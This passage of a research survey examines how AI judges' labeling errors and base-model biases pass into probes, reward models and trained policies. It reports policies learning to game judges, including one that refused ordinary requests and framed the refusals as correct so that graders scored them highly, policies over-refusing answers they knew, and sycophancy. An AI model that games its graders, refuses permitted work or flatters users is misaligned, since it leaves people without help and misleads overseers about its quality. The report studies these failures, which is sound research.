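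On a set of chatbot answers rated by people, label-free probes and probes fitted to human labels both reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.8. Across six other datasets and four model families, the label-free probes agreed with people more often than the models' written verdicts did, except with the smallest model. So a direction for text quality can be prominent in a model's activations before anyone supplies a label. If labels are needed only to pick out that direction, fairly inaccurate labels might be enough.

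Labeling errors can wash out if the true property is easier to find in the activations than the judge's errors are, which requires the model to represent that property. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people of many cultural backgrounds. In a pretrained model, preferred and rejected replies had clearly different average activations. In the model's standard version, which had been trained to follow instructions and mainstream preferences, the difference was much smaller or absent.

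The first step can also work against the third. The research group EleutherAI compares the third step to a Bayesian prior, because the pretrained model starts out favouring the truth even though the labels are better evidence for the labeler's habits. More labels strengthen that evidence and weaken the prior's influence, so the extra data that removes random errors can bring back the systematic ones.

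### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The best-known evidence that a model can outgrow its labels comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were interested in how humans might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the humans. They trained a weak teacher on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger student on those labels. Both came from the GPT-4 family. They measured success as

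performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the same strong model trained on true labels. A student that copies its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0, and one that does as well as with true labels scores 1.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered between almost none of the gap and over 40%. On reward modelling, the task closest to this report's subject, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and largest student.

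Burns and colleagues also found plenty of imitation. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. In several settings, accuracy on the true labels rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. They note that with infinite data, a student simply trained on its teacher's labels should imitate the teacher perfectly and recover none of the performance gap.

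Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which limits how far the result applies to judge models. Developers usually choose a strong model as the judge and often build the tool on a weaker one, as Venhoff and colleagues did in their steering study. This reverses the weak-to-strong arrangement, so there is less reason to expect the weaker model to correct the stronger one's errors.

### When students imitate their teachers

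Later work clarifies when the correction fails. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites theory that students outperform their teachers because they cannot fit the teachers' mistakes, and findings that the gain is larger when the student fits the teacher's labels less well. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) emphasizes complementary knowledge. A student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% when trained on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy if each is right about things the other gets wrong, but errors that both make go uncorrected.

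Beating the teacher can also be a low bar. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, report how well students did before training, which puts the gains in perspective. Their table of results on general-knowledge questions includes these two pairs (average accuracy in percent):

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | After teacher's labels | After true labels |
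|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B and 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 |

The OLMo student finished 31.6 points ahead of its teacher, but it was already 30.7 points ahead before training on any labels. The teacher's labels improved it only an eighth as much as true labels did. The Qwen student got most of the improvement available from true labels, so the outcome depends heavily on the student-teacher pair.

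Uzunoğlu and colleagues then trained a small network to predict from the teacher's activations which labels were right, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right. This raised the OLMo student to 80.9%. Training the network required true labels, but these could come from a different set of questions.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies systematic errors. A teacher model learns from data with few examples of a minority group, such as birds photographed against an unusual background, and then labels images for a student model. In the paper's linear model, the student always outperforms the teacher, given enough labels, if the minority group makes up the same share of both models' training data. If the shares differ, the student can do worse than the teacher even with unlimited labels.

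The effect is easiest to calculate when the teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways. The teacher's error from the group imbalance is then proportional to (test share − teacher's share)², and the student's to (student's share − teacher's share)². If a minority group makes up 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data, these factors are 0.01 for the teacher and 0.09 for the student, so the imbalance adds nine times as much error to the student as to the teacher.

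Liu and colleagues checked this on four image benchmarks. They trained only a final classifier on top of frozen vision models, so their students closely resemble probes. When the teacher's data was unbalanced, giving the student a more balanced set of images reduced its advantage over the teacher. A developer who deliberately collects unusual texts for a judge to label could face a similar problem, since the judge may label those texts worst. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The theory assumes that the teacher could represent the right answer but learned it imprecisely, so it does not cover a judge that cannot represent the right answer at all.

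### A probe on the judge's own activations

Recent evidence for the third step comes from Mukherjee and Sitaram, who tested 50 judge models on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. Even after they averaged over both orders of the answers, the verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is below chance.

They then used human labels to fit a probe to the same judges' activations, without changing the judges. They applied the judge's own final output step to the activations at each layer to get a provisional verdict. The probe assigns a weight to each layer's verdict and adds an offset, so it has 41 parameters for a judge with 40 layers. This probe agreed with the human labels 75.8% of the time, and a probe that read the activations more fully reached 84.6%.

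With a small set of human labels, the small probe outperformed fixes that needed none. Using 256 labels, it averaged 68.2% across six judges and four benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for the raw verdicts, 58.1% for a majority vote over five verdicts, and 61.7% for a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position. With 3,349 labels and a larger judge, the probe scored 75.3% on 590 new items, compared with 70.0% for the verdicts and 65.9% for a version of the judge retrained on the same labels with standard settings.

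Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether better labels make better policies. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, to train small policies on pairs labelled by the judge's verdict, by the probe or by people. They then measured each policy's percentage agreement with human preferences on held-out pairs.

| Data | Judge | Policy | Judge's verdicts | Probe labels | Human labels |
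|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 7B | 1.5B | 46.3 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| LLMBar | 7B | 3B | 62.5 | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 7B | 1.5B | 90.6 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 9B | 1.5B | 94.0 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 7B | 3B | 92.3 | 93.4 | 96.3 |

Mukherjee and Sitaram count four wins for the probe and call the last row a tie because a second run showed no difference. The probe's gain is small on RewardBench 2 and large on LLMBar, though LLMBar has only 80 items.

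Some of the improvement comes from surface features such as answer length. On LLMBar, a classifier that saw only the lengths of the answers matched the human labels 80% of the time, more often than the 41-parameter probe. The probe could therefore learn from the human labels that shorter answers tend to be the preferred ones in that benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 61.0%, compared with 50.0% for shuffled labels. On benchmarks where length did not predict the human label, the probe had little or no advantage over averaging the verdicts across both orders. A probe fitted on LLMBar also lost 29 points when applied to RewardBench 2 without new labels.

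This is good evidence that a judge's activations can contain the right answer when its verdict is wrong. But the probe found that answer using human labels, so the result doesn't show that a tool trained on the judge's labels would find it. On LLMBar the verdicts were wrong more often than right, so a probe that fitted them faithfully would have learned to prefer the worse answer. In another comparison, fine-tuning a small set of added weights in the judge made even better use of human labels. It scored 72.4% with 256 of them, against 63.4% for the probe and 55.0% for the verdicts.

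### Spreading a few hundred human labels

Galatolo and Beloucif used a method called label propagation. They fitted a linear probe to a language model's activations on 500 human-labelled pairs of replies, used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs, and trained policies on the result. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the probes agreed with the original labels only 58–62% of the time. Human annotators agree with each other about 63% of the time on the same data, so much of that error may be unavoidable.

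Even these poor labels were useful. The researchers used DPO to train some policies on the probe's 50,000 labels and others on the original 500, then had a judge model pick the better replies. The policy trained on the probe's labels won for four of five models. It still won for four of five when the other policy was trained on 1,000 original labels, but lost for all five when the other policy had 2,500. The probe's 50,000 labels were therefore about as useful as one or two thousand original ones.

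Four people also compared replies from some of the policies with replies from policies trained on all 50,000 original labels. With IPO, a variant of DPO that is less prone to overfitting, the policy trained on probe labels won 76.2% of the comparisons and lost 19.0%. With DPO and the same base model, it won 20.9% and lost 65.1%. The training method can therefore matter as much as the labels.

IPO's 76.2% win rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Galatolo and Beloucif report 250 comparisons per result, but no whole number of wins out of 250 gives 76.2%. The percentages fit 16 wins, one tie and four losses out of 21, and a sample that small would give the win rate a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 89%. In their judge model's comparisons, the same IPO policy lost to the one trained on original labels, with 34.4% wins and 44.8% losses over 500 samples.

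The direction again came from human labels, and the probe only applied it to more data. Galatolo and Beloucif warn that the probe would apply a bias in the first 500 labels just as widely. If a judge model wrote those 500 labels, the probe would also pass on the judge's systematic errors.

### Probes fitted only to another model's labels

EleutherAI ran an experiment closer to the case this report examines, with no human labels in the probes' training data. A small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, labelled text for 21 language tasks, and the researchers used those labels to train probes on the activations of a larger model, Llama 3 8B. They tried logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a text by the labels of the 50 texts with the most similar activations.

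The larger model, fine-tuned on the same labels, beat the small model on all 21 tasks. The probes did poorly on many of the tasks and only occasionally beat the fine-tuned model. Neither changing the layer or regularisation strength nor using a probe to discard the labels it most disagreed with helped consistently. These probes had few parameters and a capable underlying model, so their poor results suggest that those two things are not enough to remove a labeler's errors.

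## The case that the biases come from the underlying model, not the labels

The copying and washing-out views both concern what happens to errors in the labels. A third view is that a tool's biases come from its base model, the pretrained language model it is built from. Reward models, probes and steering vectors all depend on representations that this model had before the judge labelled anything. If the base model already favours confident text, the tool may favour it too, even if the labels contain no errors.

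Developers pretrain most language models on similar text, so a judge and a tool built from its labels may share a bias that neither passed to the other. In that case, their agreement is weak evidence that the tool learned the bias from the labels, and cleaner labels may not reduce it much.

Reward model training can leave such a bias in place because the Bradley–Terry penalty depends only on the pairs in the training data. If no pair bears on whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love", training is unlikely to change how the base model ranks them.

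### Reward models based on Llama and Gemma

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. It used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study with this method, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how much the reward models' token rankings differed. One Gemma-based model ranked forms of "Love" first and a Llama-based one ranked forms of "Freedom" first, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

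Christian and colleagues measured this difference with a psychological word list that separates agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") from communion (relationships, as in "friends" and "love"). They asked for the best thing in 27 phrasings and the worst thing in another 27. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers for the best thing than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models were not simply favouring familiar words. The effect was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

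The Llama-based models favored agency words only relative to the Gemma-based ones. Their ten top-scoring tokens included, on average, 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and none for the Gemma-based models. Results for a second list, of moral terms, were less clear. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing, which looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a value judgment.

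The same split between agency and communion appeared in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to these words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the original pretrained ones. Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In the theory of RLHF, training a model on a reward multiplies each answer's probability by an amount that depends on its reward, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities can serve as an implied reward. Tokens that neither model would ever write can have extreme ratios, so they weighted the result by the average probability:

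score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where *p* is Gemma's probability for a token and *q* is Llama's. A word with probabilities of 2% and 50% scores 0.84, and one that both models almost never write scores about 0. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

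### Identical data, different base models

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same data and settings for both. On about 77,000 Skywork preferences, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. Training had raised the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores for communion words such as "marriages", so the labels were making the two rankings more similar.

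They repeated the training on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Judge models can label that many cheaply, so more labels may reduce this bias even if cleaner labels do not.

That remedy failed for a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B. Its reward model favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and still differed from the other two at the largest amount of data. Qwen's preference for communion, if anything, grew during training on Skywork. A bias left over from pretraining should shrink or stay the same, so the labels and the base model probably acted together. Two reward models trained by other developers also still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities,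 and it may have preserved its biases too.

These results show that a base model can bias a reward model, but they are weaker evidence about errors, because no answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?" is correct and reward models normally score whole replies. Christian and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so retraining all the weights might have removed more of the gap.

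Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in a question. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same data. On a clustering score from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014, so even the grouping by base model was loose. The pattern also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained without LoRA.

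Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closer to varying the labeler in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They trained Qwen and Llama models on either synthetic or human feedback, then tested how the models balance honesty against kindness, for example when commenting on a friend's bad cake. The synthetic feedback moved both models toward informative answers and the human feedback moved them toward kind ones, but the difference between Qwen and Llama persisted. The two datasets also reward different qualities, so the shift can't be attributed to the labeler alone.

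### Sycophancy before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied when sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, appears during training. Researchers often attribute this bias to preference data that favours agreeable answers. The team tested three small open models after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, after preference training, and at final release.

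SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez benchmark measures how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated. ELEPHANT measures how often it validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing of a personal problem. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
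|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
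| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. After SFT, every model had at least 92% of its score after preference training and at least 85% of its final score. These ratios overstate the role of the early stages on the Perez benchmark, because a neutral model would score 50% there, not 0. Measured from 50%, OLMo 3 had 68% of its final sycophancy after SFT and Tülu 3 had 80%. Most of OLMo 3's later increase came after preference training, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

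The evidence against preference training as the main cause is therefore fairly good for these models, but it does not show that pretraining is the cause. ELEPHANT scores rose by 27 to 35 points during SFT, so the models learned much of this behaviour from example answers. SmolLM3's SycEval score fell to 24.5% at a stage between pretraining and SFT, and SFT then more than doubled it. Yang and colleagues also point out that other language models, which had been through preference training, wrote a sizable portion of the SFT data. The labels used to train those models may therefore have caused some of the sycophancy.

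Language models also judged the answers on all three benchmarks. If those models fail to detect some kind of flattery, the scores will not reflect it at any stage.

Wherever the bias came from, the model already has it after SFT, before a developer uses the model to build a reward model or probe. Cleaner labels for the reward model or probe would not change that.

### An experiment to divide the blame

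Christian and colleagues changed the base model and kept the labels fixed, so their comparison isolates the effect of the base model. It cannot reveal a bias that both reward models learned from the labels. Yang and colleagues followed models through training, which shows when a bias appears, but each stage changes both the data and the training method, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. Neither study varied the judge, so neither can show how much bias a different judge would remove.

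A crossed experiment could. Several judges would label the same pairs of replies, and researchers would train a reward model from each base model on each judge's labels, repeating every combination with different random seeds. They would then test the reward models on pairs whose correct answer people had established. The result for each combination splits into parts:

bias = overall average + judge effect + base effect + interaction + random variation

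The interaction is any extra bias from a particular pairing of judge and base model. The table gives invented percentages, averaged over seeds, for how often a reward model scores a longer but worse answer higher than a shorter, better one.

| Labels from | Llama-based reward model | Gemma-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama judge | 36 | 28 |
| Gemma judge | 22 | 18 |
| People | 16 | 12 |

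The two judge rows average 26. The choice of judge moves the result 6 points above or below that, the choice of base model moves it 3, and the interaction moves it 1. Variance depends on the squares of these numbers, so the judge accounts for 36/46 = 78% of it, the base model 20% and the interaction 2%. This developer should change the judge first. If the third view were right, the columns would differ much more than the rows.

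The human row is needed because variance measures only differences. If both judges favour long answers, their shared bias raises the average without adding to either one's share of the variance. With human labels, the average falls to 14, and we can attribute the 12-point drop to the judges. The remaining 14 points could come from the base models or from people's preference for long answers.

Such an experiment is affordable. With four judges, four base models and three seeds, it requires 48 training runs but only four sets of AI labels. The models could be as small as those of Christian and colleagues.

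### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning suggests that the effect of training data can depend on the model trained on it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. The researchers told a teacher model to love cats, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the cat. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, though it can transfer between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

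The usual explanation is that a model's tendencies are entangled. An instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers a model is likely to produce, and training a copy of that model to produce those numbers also changes how it responds about cats. In a different model, the same numbers may be linked to something else or to nothing.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using LoRA matrices of different sizes. The share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at a medium size, but was only 10.3% at the largest. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when they tested the model without the system prompt used in training.

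A judge can pass on a trait in this way without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write number sequences and a copy instructed to love cats choose between them. Training the neutral model on those choices increased its preference for cats, and training it on the reversed choices reduced that preference. However, the researchers picked the sequences whose probability rose most when they added the instruction about cats, rather than using ordinary verdicts from the judge. The choices therefore reflected only how the biased judge differed from a neutral one.

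Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, did not remove the common part. Their student models wrote numbers or made-up syllables, and the reward was the probability that an animal-loving judge assigned to each text. When the judge was the student's own base model, the student picked up the preference in 17 of 46 usable set-ups. The shifts were small. They typically changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by several percent and rarely changed the students' answers.

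Kim and Choi then kept the same students but changed the judges, which covers part of the crossed experiment. Judges from another model family still showed their animal preference in their scores, but they favoured different texts, and no set-up produced reliable transfer. Larger judges gave the same result, even when they came from the student's own family. A shared model family was evidently not enough for reliable transfer, though the tests may have missed a weak effect.

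In these last two studies, the judge acquired the trait from an instruction or from fine-tuning, and the student acquired it from the judge's choices or scores. This copying depends on a shared base model, so it only partly supports the third view. A developer could probably prevent it by choosing a judge with a different base model from the tool's, but this would not remove a bias that the tool's base model already had.

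## Reward models: does training enlarge the judge's errors?

Whether a reward model's bias comes from its labels or its base model, the developer next trains a policy to score as highly as possible on that reward model. Before this training, a small bias does limited damage, since a judge that slightly prefers confident replies still gets most comparisons right. But training changes what the policy writes, so if a confident tone slightly raises the reward, the policy can end up using that tone in nearly every reply.

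### How a small bonus grows

Most training methods reward replies that score well and penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model, which keeps its text fluent. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − λ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that the policy can write only two replies, and that the confident one earns *b* more reward than the hesitant one. If the starting model writes the confident reply with probability p₀ and the trained policy writes it with probability *p*, training maximizes

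p·b − λ [p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^(b/λ)

The best policy therefore multiplies the odds of the confident reply by e^(b/λ). With more than two replies, it multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

In the earlier example of a reward made up of quality plus style, a confident tone earned a bonus of 0.5. At λ = 0.1, this bonus multiplies the odds of the confident reply by e⁵, or about 148. The judge picks the confident one of two equally good replies 62% of the time. A policy that started out writing each reply half the time would end up writing the confident one 99% of the time. In the same example, a flawed, confident reply scored 1.5 and a correct, hesitant one scored 1.3. The judge picks the flawed reply 55% of the time,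 but the trained policy writes it 88% of the time. A policy trained on true quality would write it 5% of the time.

The size of the effect depends on the penalty weight λ. At λ = 1, a policy that starts from even odds ends up with the same 62–38 split as the judge, and any smaller λ exaggerates the judge's preference. With no penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring reply. Training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, so the actual shift is often smaller.

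In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they trained a policy against a smaller model, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the gold model rose at first and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

### Training on tasks with an answer key

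The clearest evidence that training enlarges a judge's errors comes from tasks with an answer key, where researchers can measure the result without a second judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies to solve grade-school maths problems, with a reward based on a judge model's confidence that the final answer was correct. The judge never saw the answer key, and the training included no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Wang set each judge's cutoff so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, then tracked the share of wrong answers it accepted. The table shows six of the twelve pairings, in percent.

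| Judge | Policy | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 33 | 2 | 43 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33 | 9 | 45 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33 | 25 | 27 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33 | 33 | 16 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 61 | 44 | 54 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61 | 61 | 22 | 54 |

The judges' error rates rose because the policies learned to write the kinds of wrong answers that the judges accept. The judges did not change during training. In the third row, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell by 8 points. In one wrong answer that the 7B judge accepted, every step is right except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

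Judges that were more accurate at the start tended to show a smaller rise in how often they accepted wrong answers. Across the twelve pairings, a judge's initial AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the size of that eventual rise. Even so, the 7B judge's error rate more than doubled with both policies. In those two runs, the policies were wrong about as often as before, but their wrong answers had become more convincing to the judge.

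As a control, Wang also trained both policies on the answer key. This raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by about 5 points, so that policy could have improved with a better reward. The 0.5B policy made no detectable gain. The 7B judge therefore probably did not cause that policy's flat accuracy, though the weaker judges probably did cause its steep losses.

### Single mistakes and whole categories

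Some wrong verdicts affect only the question being judged, while others change how the policy treats every similar question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, separated the two in 814 training runs. Most of their policies, based on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, either answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" half a point, so answering had a higher expected score only if the judge would accept the answer more than half the time.

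A judge's errors about single answers barely spread to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the policy had memorised wrong answers that its judge rewarded. On new questions, the gap was 3 points.

A judge's errors about a category spread widely. At their default cutoff, judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the cutoff until each judge accepted only 35% of the starting policy's answers. The training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that the Llama policy answered correctly. A judge based on Qwen3.5 9B rejected 11 of these answers. For example, it rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% probability of being correct, and the cutoff was above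 98%.

After training, the Llama policy refused to answer 98% of questions about the 187 other capitals of former states that it could name before training. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had left most of that knowledge intact.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts on all 750 training questions and edited only the 12 about former states. For this test they used a more lenient cutoff, at which the judge accepted as many answers as were correct under the answer key. The Llama policy refused 5% of new questions about the capitals of former states when all 12 verdicts were set to "correct", and 90% when all 12 were set to "incorrect".

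Training made one judge's error slightly worse for questions about former states and almost removed it for questions about present-day ones. At the strict cutoff, the judge, which was based on OLMo 2 13B, rejected 84% of the Llama policy's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained on it refused 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones, so what had been a difference of degree in the judge became close to a rule in the policy.

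Overall statistics would not have shown the loss. Policies trained with these judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, while policies trained with random rejections, which abstained equally often, refused 26.6. To see the difference, a developer has to think of the right categories and break refusals down by them.

Yue and Vance also tested a reward that needs no judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy and rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 samples agreed on it. On average, this reward performed within 0.2 points of the answer key on a 100-point scale, and the policies refused to give only about a tenth of the former-state capitals they had known. The method suits short factual answers because it is easy to tell whether two of them agree. The evidence on categories is also limited to such answers. In one attempt to extend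 the experiment to refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster in categories, which left open whether the findings on categories apply there.

### When the grader has the same weakness

Developers mostly use judges for tasks without an answer key, so researchers often let a stronger model decide what counts as correct. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave this role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It scored replies from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained judges on about 164,000 scored examples, starting from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

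Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, and most of those had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Finally, gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' replies to 1,000 new prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, the policies' reward kept rising, in most cases to the maximum of 9, but their grades from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall, but a KL penalty did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the grades kept rising, most rapidly after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

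A judge's initial agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict which of these would happen. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Fell |
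| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

An agreement score measures a judge on ordinary replies. During training, the policy moves towards unusual replies that the judge overrates, and a fixed test set contains few of those.

The rising grades were misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that presented the refusal as correct. These replies were useless to the person asking, but gpt-oss-120b graded them highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern.

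The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. In the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's replies with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy, a small model by current standards, won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85% and o4-mini at 80%. It scored 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared replies in pairs, used a similar trick to score 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts.

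Calling a judge "gold" is therefore risky, because its own errors become part of the standard. A falling grade shows that the policy is exploiting an error that the training judge makes and the grader does not, but a rising grade can mean either that the replies are better or that both judges make the same error. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and probably acquired some of its weaknesses. People discovered the problem here by reading the outputs, after neither the grader nor a second benchmark had detected it.

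### Tracing biases to the training data

To see which features a policy could exploit, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined five that are common in text written by language models: length, list-like structure, technical jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite replies to contain more of it while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the preferences of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature.

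The reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. The training labels favoured structure much less often, so training appears to have enlarged that preference. However, much of it may not be an error, because people who saw the rewritten pairs preferred structure about as often as the reward models did.

The percentages also measure how often one score is higher, regardless of the margin. Suppose labelers choose the structured reply in 65.5% of otherwise equal pairs, the rate in the training data. A reward model that reproduces this rate exactly adds 0.64 to the structured reply's score, since σ(0.64) ≈ 0.655. It therefore scores the structured reply higher in 100% of these pairs. A similar effect may explain part of the reward models' strong preference for jargon, which the labels favoured only slightly.

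The size of the bonus matters when a policy trains on it. At λ = 0.1, a bonus of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a structured reply by about 600. The bonus for jargon, which the labels favor less strongly, is 0.18 and multiplies the odds by about 6. These estimates assume that the features themselves influenced the labelers, but structured replies may also have been better in other ways.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models preferred the more sycophantic reply about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time. A reward model trained on the models' labels would therefore learn from a stronger preference for sycophancy than one trained on human labels.

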